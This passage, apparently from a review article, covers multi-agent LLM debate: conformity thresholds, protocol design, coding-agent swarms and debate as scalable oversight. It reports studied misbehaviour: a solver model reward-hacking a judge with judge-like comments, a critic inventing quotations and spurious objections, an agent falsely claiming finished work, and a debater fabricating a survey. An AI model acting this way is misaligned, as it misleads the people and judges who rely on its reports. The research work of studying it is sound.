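If agents never internalize (*a* = 0), the threshold is 1, so a correct minority can recover as long as it sometimes speaks up. If reconsidering is no better than a coin toss (*r* = 0.5), γ is zero and even complete honesty doesn't help. The main difference from Choi and colleagues' urns, in which nothing favors the truth, is that Mansuri and colleagues allow for a pull toward the right answer. The experiments have to show whether that pull exists.

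The threshold also depends on a majority that can outweigh a single dissenting agent, so it disappears when each agent sees only one other agent. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* presents a different model with a similar tipping point, in which a group develops a shared bias once conformity passes a critical level.

### Comparing public answers with private ones

To estimate the rates, Mansuri and colleagues sent each agent's input to the model twice in every round, once asking for a public answer and once for an answer that nobody else would see. They looked at cases where an agent's previous private answer differed from the visible majority. They estimated *c* as how often the agent's next public answer matched the majority, and *a* as the share of those cases in which its new private answer matched as well. For γ, they compared how often private answers changed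 from wrong to right and from right to wrong when others disagreed.

The measured *c*, called the withholding rate, therefore also includes agents that new evidence has persuaded. For models that reason before answering, the private answer had usually changed too, and the evidence shared by that point mostly supported the majority. Only the share *c*(1 − *a*) is withholding.

In the main task, a hiring panel of five agents chose between two candidates by counting positive findings, and the one with more findings was the right choice. The shared briefing had three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also had one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so they saw the weaker candidate ahead by four to three. In some versions, up to three agents had enough findings to choose correctly from the start. In each of three rounds, an agent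 named a candidate and could disclose one finding.

The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8, under three conditions. In the first, they asked agents to be honest and told them that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". In the second, they added no instruction. In the third, they asked agents to value cohesion and warned that contradicting the group had bad consequences. Agents stated the majority's answer least often under the honesty instruction and most often under the cohesion instruction.

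The gain from discussion (the final vote's accuracy minus the first vote's) fell as *c* rose above a group's threshold. Asking for honesty increased the gain but didn't bring the reasoning models below their thresholds, which were low because these models so often internalized the majority's answer.

Turning reasoning off, or down in the case of Gemini, which allowed only a lower setting, raised both net correction and the gain from discussion in all six models where the researchers tried it. Internalization fell or stayed the same. The improvement is probably partly due to what the agents chose to share. Reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own current choice. GPT-4o mini shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, although it used that evidence less well. The panel task needs little more than counting, so this result doesn't justify turning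 reasoning off for difficult mathematics.

The researchers also fixed *c* directly, since these comparisons don't prove that *c* itself changes the outcome. For four models, a program replaced each public answer with either the agent's private answer (*c* = 0) or the visible majority's answer (*c* = 1). The results changed as the researchers had predicted. Setting *c* to 1 nearly removed the gain, while setting it to 0 increased the gain only for GPT-4o mini. In the other three models, public and private answers already matched.

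The first of these results is weaker than it looks because the researchers scored groups by their final public answers. A program that keeps replacing those answers with the majority's will almost always preserve the initial majority. The test with *c* = 0 is more informative, but the outcome changed for only one model.

### Does the model reconcile the conflicting reports?

Mansuri and colleagues suggest that their threshold explains why debate helps in some studies and not in others. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* that five debate methods did not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods across nine benchmarks. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini scored 83.4% alone on a set of legal questions, while groups of three reached at most 80.6% with debate. But debate beat a vote on Liang and colleagues'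 trick puzzles.

The threshold is consistent with some of these results. Trick puzzles tend to produce a wrong majority, and the opponent in those debates ensured that someone disagreed. Groups whose members give in easily, like many of those in BenchForm, should gain less from discussion.

But the model has been tested on a much more restricted kind of discussion than most debates, which center on the agents' reasons. In the tests, agents could name an answer and disclose one piece of evidence, but they could not argue freely. The equations also allow only two answers. Mansuri and colleagues argue that this is the hardest case for recovery, because all the errors support the same wrong answer.

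Another problem is that a model may not say what it believes, if it believes anything, even in a private answer that it is told nobody will see. When agents gave their public and private answers in a single reply, measured internalization fell, which raises the estimated threshold, but the gain from discussion hardly changed. So whether a group counts as above or below its threshold depends partly on how the researchers asked for the answers.

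The model's most serious gap is that it has no way for new facts to change minds. An agent on the hiring panel that has seen four findings for the wrong candidate and three for the right one needs only two more for the right one to switch. Groups with a wrong majority recovered more often than the model predicted, and these recoveries came when agents shared private evidence. On MuSiQue, a set of questions whose supporting documents the researchers divided among the agents, estimated net correction was negative, so the model predicted no recovery, but the groups still gained from discussion.

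The model therefore reconciles the reports only in part. It ranks groups fairly well on three of four tasks, and it explains why honesty alone may not be enough. Two simpler differences probably account for more of the conflict. Studies that compare debate with a single agent credit debate with gains that a vote would also have produced. Discussion can also help much more when agents hold different facts than when they all have the same question and training. Neither Du and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues asked their agents for private answers, so we can't tell which side of the threshold those early successes fell on.

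## Design choices that keep agents on the subject

Collecting the agents' answers before they begin to talk lets the group fall back on a vote if the discussion achieves nothing. This takes almost no extra work, and several other safeguards need only a few lines in a prompt or in the program that passes messages. Most of the experiments concern early agreement, and far fewer test remedies for drift into procedure or politeness.

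### Answering before reading the others

Early choices can influence a whole group. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents made recommendations either alone or after seeing the others' current recommendations. All 13 models chose differently when they could see the others' choices. The shift was about nine times as large as in Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people saw how often others had downloaded each song, and four times as large as in a version of Music Lab that also listed songs in order of popularity. These multiples are rough because the agents and the people had different tasks.

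In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested independent drafting with three copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The copies normally spoke in turn, and the later speakers mostly polished the first one's answer. When each had to write its own draft first, accuracy on questions that need several steps of reasoning rose by a reported 3.3 percentage points, although the averages in the paper differ by 4.5. The largest gain, 7.4 points, came from a stricter version in which the agents never discussed anything and each saw only the solutions from the previous turn before writing a new one.

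Agents' independent drafts don't stay independent for long once the agents read each other's messages. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026), 25 agents with different assigned roles and opinions on abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections exchanged messages for ten rounds. A second model scored each message from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for), and the variance of these scores measured the spread of opinion. The spread fell by 70 to 86% on average, depending on who could read whom, and about two thirds of that fall came by round two. It also fell by 44% among agents that reread only their own messages, so reading other agents' messages did not cause all of the loss.

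Fadel and colleagues also had agents write a private reply in every round and told them to rely on their own view in public. The public messages then took an average of 3.9 rounds to lose half their spread, instead of 2.8, but the private ones lost it as quickly as in groups without the remedy. A private answer is most useful if the agent writes it before reading anyone else's, and the program should store it because later answers can't replace it.

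In most debates, one program runs all the agents and can hold back their messages. This is harder if the agents belong to different people or can reach each other through shared files. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* mentions agents that deliberated when they were not supposed to, and describes a prototype meant to prevent this. In it, three agents run in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that other software can't read or alter. Each agent commits to a forecast for a prediction market before it sees the others' forecasts.

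A cryptographic commitment lets an agent fix its answer while keeping it secret. The agent publishes a code calculated from its answer and a secret random number, and nobody can work out the answer from the code. It later reveals the answer and the number, so anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the answer hasn't changed. Free Systems gives no accuracy results and says only that the demo "kinda works". Its developer has also noticed that commitments don't stop three agents from all reading the same corrupted data.

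### Different models, facts and roles

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so replacing some of them with other models should make agreement more informative. But the improvement may be smaller than expected. Fadel and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models, which gave the same wrong answers far more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greatest among the most accurate models.

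Diversity can also mean adding weaker members. Suppose an agent is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and two copies of it make exactly the same mistakes, so a vote among the three is right 80% of the time. Now replace the copies with two other models that are each right with probability *x* and make independent errors. The majority is right with probability:

0.8 × (2*x* − *x*²) + 0.2 × *x*² = 1.6*x* − 0.6*x*²

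Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time votes with two newcomers that are each right with probability *x*, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 83% of the time if *x* is 0.7, but only 74% if *x* is 0.6. The mixed group does better than the first model alone only if the newcomers are right more than two thirds of the time, and real models' errors are not fully independent. Consistent with this, Wynn and colleagues' group with one of each model did far worse on exam questions than its best member alone.

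Giving each agent different facts can reduce repetition, because each agent then has something new to tell the others. But agents may not share their facts, as often happened in Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks. Dividing the facts therefore makes sense mainly when there is too much material for one agent, or when the facts belong to different people. The program should then make every agent disclose its facts, which worked well in the same tests.

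Giving agents different roles is easier than giving them different facts, but it adds no knowledge. An agent playing a health researcher has no more survey data than its copies, and the one in Becker and colleagues' debate made up a survey. Roles can still slow agreement slightly. In another of Fadel and colleagues' tests, each agent had to begin every message with a sentence about its role's everyday concerns, reason from that, and not treat agreement as a reason. Groups kept a wider spread of opinions with this rule than without it in 74 of 108 runs, and the rule added one sentence to each message. The questions were matters of opinion, so the wider spread doesn't mean the answers were better.

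### Limiting what a message may contain

A message format that allows only a claim, its evidence and an objection excludes thanks and version numbers. *FinCom* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, called "Disagree-or-Commit", in a simulated investment committee. Each agent must either criticize the earlier reasoning or support it with new evidence. An agent that wrote only "I agree with everyone" would break the rule, but it could still comply by making a trivial criticism.

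The form can also steer the discussion in unwanted ways. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents solve logic puzzles by deciding whether each player is a knight, a knave or a spy. They debate one player at a time, which keeps each claim narrow. But each agent has to say which other agents it agrees with, which draws attention to who is on which side. Each agent also has to choose a role for the player and may not answer "unknown", so a guess looks the same as a conclusion.

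The best evidence for requiring certain content in messages comes from Li and colleagues, whose GPT-4.1 groups did much better when each agent had to share facts and argue against the leading option before the vote. Requiring content is probably safer than only banning it. For example, banning frameworks kept GPT-5.2 from drifting into procedural talk only when it also had an ordinary subject to discuss.

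Agents can do worse when they see too little of each other's work. Kaesberg and colleagues let agents share their reasoning but not their final answers, hoping they would judge the arguments instead of agreeing with a conclusion. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and the answers became more alike.

Some systems shorten what agents read instead of what they write. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of debate designs, describes systems that replace the transcript with a shared summary, and others in which a judge summarizes each round. Agents then don't have to read each other's thanks and repetition. This also gives the summarizer a lot of power, since an objection raised only once is easy to leave out.

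### An assigned dissenter

An assigned dissenter has to argue against the group even when the group is right, so the role is most useful in groups that are usually wrong. Li and colleagues' results fit this: a dissenter helped GPT-4.1, which was usually wrong, and badly hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was usually right. Designers rarely know which kind of group they have for a new question.

Even a dissenter with the right answer may have little effect. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) showed 12 open models a wrong majority answer on questions they could also answer alone, and labeled the other participants as members of the model's own group or of another one. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The table shows how often models gave up their own answer for the majority's wrong one. The rate without labels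 or a dissenter was 13.3%.

| Wrong majority | No dissenter | Correct dissenter from model's own group | Correct dissenter from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A correct dissenter from the same group as the majority made almost no difference, and a correct dissenter from the other group made models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. By contrast, a single ally in Asch's experiments with people cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

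Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate in the condition without labels, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the labels' effect. It uses some extra tokens and doesn't require any agent to argue for a view that may be wrong. But it doesn't guarantee a better discussion, because reasoning models in Mansuri and colleagues' hiring panels gained less from discussion.

Asking every agent to be more critical is even less effective. Kaesberg and colleagues gained about one percentage point from this kind of prompt and did not consider the gain reliable. Mansuri and colleagues' honesty instruction also helped only partly.

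### Hidden identities

A debate prompt normally tells an agent which answer is its own and which came from a peer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied the effect of these labels by extending the urn model from their work on voting. In this model, an agent that disagrees with a peer adds balls to its urn for both answers, but the labels can make it add more for one than the other.

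Suppose the urn holds five balls for the agent's own answer and three for its peer's. If the agent adds one ball for its own answer and four for the peer's, it will give the peer's answer with probability 7/13, or 54%. If it can't tell which answer is whose, it adds one ball for each answer, and the probability falls to 4/10, or 40%.

Choi and colleagues measured how often agents took their peer's answer after a disagreement, minus how often they kept their own. An agent that switches 80% of the time and stays 20% has a gap of 0.6. The gap should average zero between copies of one model, because neither copy has better judgment than the other. It was 0.608 for Qwen 2.5 32B on exam questions, and removing the labels reduced it to 0.024. Most of the models tested took the peer's answer more often than they kept their own, although Mistral 7B did the opposite on math word problems.

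Hiding identities is easy, and the program can keep the names in its log for human readers. But a gap near zero shows only that the labels no longer have influence, and the answers may be no more accurate. Treating agents equally also makes more sense when they are copies of one model than in mixed groups, where telling GPT-4o mini that the two agents outvoting it are both Mistral 7B would be useful.

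Fadel and colleagues' most effective remedy combined hidden names with other measures. The program merged near-identical arguments, grouped the rest by side, and added a note that the number of arguments is not a reason. Each agent then answered twice, with a different side listed first each time, and its position changed only if both answers moved it in the same direction. An agent whose position had not changed for two rounds also received an argument for the opposite side.

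Without a remedy, every agent with an opinion ended on the same side in 53 of 108 runs. With this remedy, that happened in only 5. Still, 91 runs with the remedy lost at least half of their spread of opinion within ten rounds, typically about a round later than without it. Part of the improvement comes directly from the rule, which blocks many changes of position and so preserves disagreement. The method also at least doubles the number of replies.

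### A facilitator

A facilitator manages the discussion without taking part in the decision. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, published in November 2026, GPT-5 facilitated groups of three people. After each message, it scored three possible interventions: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and an argument against the emerging favorite. It sent the highest-scoring one if the score was above 70 out of 100. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't simply push the group toward the right candidate.

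When the facilitator wrote in the group chat, messages of agreement rose by 59% and messages coordinating the decision rose by 54%. Vague remarks, such as saying a candidate has "many exceptional qualities", fell by 35%. The number of messages stayed about the same. The first two changes are increases in consensus and process talk, which seems odd as evidence of a better discussion.

More groups chose the right candidate, but private help worked just as well without clearly increasing coordination. The drop in vague remarks is easier to count as an improvement, especially since these groups also shared more of the facts about the best candidate that only one member knew (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7 without help).

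Success depended partly on agreement, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. They also earned a bonus for doing so. Facilitated groups were more often unanimous, so some of the gain may have come from persuading the third member when two were already right.

One reason for caution about facilitators is that they can influence a group's decision while participants feel that the process has improved. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 879 people discussed, in groups of three, how to divide real donations between charities. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, even though groups that agreed more had more say over the money. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they found the discussion more inclusive, but their participation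 was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points.

Both experiments tested facilitation with people, and agents may respond differently. DRIFTPolicy, which brings an adviser into a debate between agents, did no better than rerunning the bad turn. In *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a moderator led students and agents through phases for collecting ideas, arguing, asking questions and wrapping up. The study measured what 45 students learned, so it offers little evidence on whether such phases produce better decisions.

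### When to stop

Fixing the number of rounds limits computation, but a high number forces agents to keep writing when they have nothing to add. When Kaesberg and colleagues increased the discussion from one round to ten, accuracy tended to fall slightly, apart from an unexplained jump at the tenth. Adding agents tended to raise accuracy. In Becker and colleagues' debates, accuracy also fell between the first turn and the seventh, so one or two rounds seem a sensible default.

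Another option is to end the discussion when agents stop saying anything new. The easiest version waits until answers stop changing, but by then most of the disagreement may be gone. Fadel and colleagues noticed in earlier runs that agents mostly stopped changing their positions after about six rounds, when little diversity was left, so stopping then would only have reduced the number of messages.

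A better rule would end the discussion after a round that adds no new fact or objection. A judge model would have to read the messages to decide this, because spam is full of new words and simply counting them wouldn't work. This is only a plausible design, and the judge could easily mistake a rephrased point for a new one.

Kaesberg and colleagues found little benefit in having another agent check the group's final answer. Agents challenged the answer about 10% less often when they could read the discussion, and 60% less often on one set of questions, so a reviewer should probably see the answer without the transcript. Even then, the challenges did not improve the answers overall.

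### Voting or consensus

Kaesberg and colleagues also compared ways of reaching a decision. Under consensus rules, agents revised a shared answer until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed. Under voting rules, they discussed several answers and then voted. These are the average scores for Llama 3 8B:

| Task | One agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
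| Harder exam questions | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Expert science questions | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Questions that need several steps | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Consensus was 2.8 points better than voting on average on the first three tasks, which mainly test knowledge, but voting was 13.2 points better on the last three, which the researchers class as reasoning tasks. They suggest that consensus makes several agents check the same fact, while voting lets them explore different lines of reasoning.

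The evidence for that explanation is uneven. Most of voting's advantage comes from the murder mysteries, where the small model often failed to follow the instructions when it worked alone or under a consensus rule. The larger Llama 3 70B followed them, and the large gap disappeared. Voting and consensus were practically tied on the multi-step questions.

Groups that voted also talked for longer than groups that used consensus, averaging 3.4 rounds compared with 1.4. Voting could not begin until the third round. The table has no column for a vote on the first answers, so we can't tell from it whether the groups needed to talk at all. With the larger model, discussion beat a single agent in only a few cases.

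In reading comprehension, consensus did better when the text did not contain an answer, and requiring all agents to agree did best. A strict agreement rule may therefore suit tasks where a confident wrong answer is worse than no answer.

### How a rule can reward bland statements

Some voting rules also reward agreement for its own sake. Kaesberg and colleagues tried approval voting, which lets an agent vote for as many answers as it likes. The agents often approved everything, and 59% of the discussions ended without a decision.

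*Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by Low and Duys (Cooperative AI Foundation, July 2026), describes Habermolt, a public platform where agents deliberate on behalf of people. Each agent interviews its user, remembers the user's views and joins discussions. Agents propose statements that everyone might accept, each agent ranks all of them, and the statement with the best overall ranking wins.

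Suppose five agents rank three statements about library hours, and a first place earns two points and a second place one.

| Statement | First places | Second places | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open on Sundays instead of Mondays | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Keep the current hours | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The hours should serve the whole community | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The third statement wins although it is only one agent's favorite and doesn't say when the library should open. Low and Duys found that their rule favored bland statements that nobody objects to, and they compare it to a popularity contest. They don't count how often this happened. Accepting only statements that name an action someone could take might help, although agents could still weaken the action.

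The platform lets users correct their agents afterwards, but Low and Duys found it hard to get users to come back. Without corrections, the agents may express the underlying model's views more than their users'.

### Planners and workers in long projects

One vote can't settle work that lasts for weeks, so the main choice is who decides what to do next. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had hundreds of agents write a web browser. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, using locks much as kiankyars's agents did. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because most of them were waiting. A version without locks ran better, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a whole feature.

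Cursor then separated the roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, while each worker finished its task without coordinating with the others. A judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. This addresses drift into procedure fairly directly, because the workers can't message each other to discuss it.

Cursor kept changing the structure. In a February post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin writes that Cursor removed the judge, along with an agent that had become a bottleneck because it checked and merged everyone's work. A single agent that had to plan, delegate, review and merge did badly, sometimes claiming to have finished when it had not. In the final design, planners write no code and can create subplanners for parts of the project. Each worker sends back one report with its results, concerns and departures from the plan. Agents also rewrite their notes instead of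 adding to them, which might have helped with the overgrown progress file in kiankyars's project.

Cursor was reporting on its own system, and outsiders found problems with the browser. A check of 100 saved versions of the code, reported on the blog emsh.cat, found none that compiled cleanly. In a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison found that automated builds failed at first, though the browser later built and ran. Lin explained that requiring every change to be free of errors had almost stopped the work. Even so, a million lines of code were poor evidence that the agents were making progress.

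A swarm may also write far more code than a simpler arrangement needs. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that one person directing one agent built a simple browser in three days with 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's browser. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two projects had different aims and a person guided the smaller one throughout.

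In July, Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published a better test. Cursor had the earlier swarm and an improved one rebuild SQLite from its manual, with the same models and time limit, and graded both on tests that the agents never saw. These are the results when all the agents used Grok 4.5:

| | Earlier swarm | Improved swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Paused before two hours | Four hours |
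| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Separate code packages | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

The earlier swarm also made about 70 times as many commits in its first two hours, most of them probably churn. Across all the model combinations, the improved swarms passed 73% to 85% of the tests by the four-hour limit, while the earlier ones passed 11% to 77%.

The earlier swarm already had planners and workers, so dividing roles was not enough to prevent duplication and conflict. Among other changes, the improved version made planners record design decisions in shared documents, gave merge conflicts to a neutral agent, and added several kinds of review, some by different models. We can't tell which change mattered most, and four combinations of models is a small sample. The improved runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565.

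Cursor never published a controlled comparison between equal agents and planners with workers. The closest comparison is in CooperBench, where pairs with a leader did better than pairs of equals, though their shared records probably explain much of the difference.

### A protocol for one question and four agents

Suppose four agents must decide whether a library should open on Sundays instead of Mondays. All of them know that a Sunday trial drew 140 visitors a day and that Mondays normally draw 90. One agent also has a calendar showing that the trial took place during exams. Another has attendance records showing that Mondays during exams draw 150. The other two have documents that turn out not to matter.

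1. **First answers.** Each agent answers alone with "Sundays", "Mondays" or "can't tell", and gives its strongest reason. The program stores the answers. In this example, three agents choose Sundays and the one with the calendar can't tell.
2. **Facts and objections.** Each agent discloses every relevant fact it holds and gives one reason against the leading answer. The exam dates and the Monday attendance records come out here.
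3. **One shared list.** The program removes names, merges duplicates and sends all the agents the same list. It leaves out thanks, plans and suggestions about format.
4. **Second answers.** Each agent answers again in private and names the fact that changed its mind, if it changed. During exams, Mondays drew 150 people and Sundays 140, so the case for switching has largely disappeared.
5. **Decision.** The program counts the votes and reports them together with the first vote and any remaining objection. A tie, or a majority for "can't tell", goes to a person.

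The whole procedure takes 12 replies, compared with 4 for a vote and 16 for a debate with three rounds after the first answers. If all four agents have the same facts and give the same first answer, the program can stop after step 1. It shouldn't stop there when the facts are divided among the agents, because they could all be missing the same connection.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| First answers | Separate drafts raised a small model's accuracy. |
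| Facts and objections | Large gains on hidden-profile tasks, but these tasks depend on missing facts. |
| One shared list | Removing names reduces bias toward peers. Its effect on accuracy is uncertain, and the rest of the step is only plausible. |
| Second answers | Experiments favor short discussions. Making agents name the fact that changed their mind is only plausible. |
| Decision | Results for voting are mixed. Sending doubtful cases to a person is only plausible. |

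None of these experiments tested all five steps together. A developer can do so with fairly little effort by running the protocol on a few hundred questions with known answers and comparing the accuracy of the two stored votes. If the second vote is no more accurate than the first, steps 2 to 4 are not worth running on that kind of question.

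## What this means for using agent discussions to oversee AI

Developers can test a protocol on questions with known answers, but they may have no answer to compare with when the work is a proof of several thousand pages or a large change to a program. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker judge (a person or a less capable model) check such work. One idea is to let capable models argue about the work, so that the judge only has to follow the argument.

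### Debate in front of a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known method for overseeing AI through agent discussion. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, so one agent can gain only if the other loses. In the multi-agent debates described in earlier sections, by contrast, the agents revise their answers together and nobody picks a winner.

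Suppose two agents are debating where a judge should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, and an agent loses if it switches to another answer, such as Hawaii, halfway through. The Alaska agent objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether the passport will arrive in time, rather than compare all the beaches and climates.

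The same narrowing can settle questions too large for the judge to check directly. If an agent claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, it also has to say how many are below half a million. Its opponent picks the half whose count it disputes, the agent splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do subtraction and check whether that number is prime.

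The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy is to be honest, because a good opponent will expose a lie. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. A simple image classifier, acting as judge, saw only six pixels of each image and named the digit correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 89% of the time, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. But neither player could lie about a pixel, whereas agents arguing in words can make false statements.

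These rules remove several causes of drift. The judge replaces the missing user as someone who needs an answer. Agents gain nothing by praising their opponents, and the limit on statements ends the exchange before the agents start saying goodbye. But a model that has learned to please its reader can try to please the judge, and talking about process can still help an agent win if a list of checks impresses the judge. If both agents open with the same wrong answer, neither can attack it without damaging its own case.

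Telling agents to oppose each other is also weaker than rewarding them for winning. Most of Ko and Geiping's debaters had opposite sides to defend, but they still agreed more as the debates went on. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning because they expected that models trained to be truthful would otherwise converge on a shared position.

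### When a debate helps the judge

Early successes came from experiments that hid information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a short story that the judge could not read. The debaters included half of New York University's debate team, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of task. Debate again helped weaker judges, and choosing more persuasive debaters helped further.

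*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat having the judge answer alone when a text was hidden from the judge, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Part of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting a text the judge lacked, which is useful but different from checking a difficult argument.

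In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for what makes debate help when nothing is hidden. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. Compared with consultancy, which has no critic, this setup raised the judge's score for recognizing both right and wrong solutions by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models. It made no clear difference for the other two. With a simpler prompt, one of the gains shrank to 7 points.

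In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test for both conditions in advance. Later rebuttals brought no measurable improvement, so a solution followed by one critique may be enough.

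Without a good critic, debate can do worse than consultancy. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, both participants could choose their own positions, and debate did worse in 11 of 16 conditions. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible.

Carro and colleagues tested people and models as judges of the same material. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the exchange.

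| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma showed statistically clear changes. The first figure for people is low because the researchers balanced the group so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. People improved with debate but not with consultancy (51% before, 49% after). Their improvement is evidence that debate can correct a mistaken judge, but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, so it doesn't show that debate makes a judge reliable.

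Most of the models already had the facts, so the debate added little except a well-written case for the wrong statement. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would reconcile their results with Khan's.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested how easily rhetoric sways human judges. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, a model had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, heavier in jargon, logically fallacious, or anchored to facts from the opening. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not that side was right.

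This result may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only debates where the rewriting had swayed at least one of six language models. They also left the other side's messages unchanged, so no opponent pointed out the fallacy or the padding. The study shows that judges are susceptible to rhetoric, but it does not test whether an opponent's rebuttals would counter it, as they are supposed to in a debate.

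People were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%, compared with 41%). But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the truthful side may have spoken first in the two easier stories.

### When opposition becomes contrarianism

An agent that gains whenever the other side loses has a reason to object even when nothing is wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model with this incentive. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) One copy of the model solved a mathematics problem and another criticized the solution. A weaker model judged the exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

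If the critic concedes and all eight verdicts go to the solver, the critic gets no reward. If it raises a quibble that changes one verdict, it gets 0.125. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also raised trivial questions, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capitals, and the judge was easily swayed.

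The solver still learned more with this critic than without one. When it trained alone, its reward rose while its accuracy fell, because it had found ways to get high scores from the judge without solving more problems correctly. Most often, it wrote comments that read as if they came from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training these appeared in nearly all its solutions. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and it stayed near its peak for much longer with the critic. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%.

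A critic can therefore be useful in training even if many of its objections are worthless. In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which solvers became more accurate while critics increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

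Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid forcing anyone to lie, so their agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The results of Elasky and colleagues, whose critics could agree with a solution, support giving critics similar freedom. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. So opposition doesn't have to produce empty objections, but these critics received no reward and had not been trained to win.

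Assigning sides to debaters may even help a little when they know the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue better for positions they hold. If the models are mistaken, however, the same tendency strengthens the wrong side.

### A flaw that nobody can find

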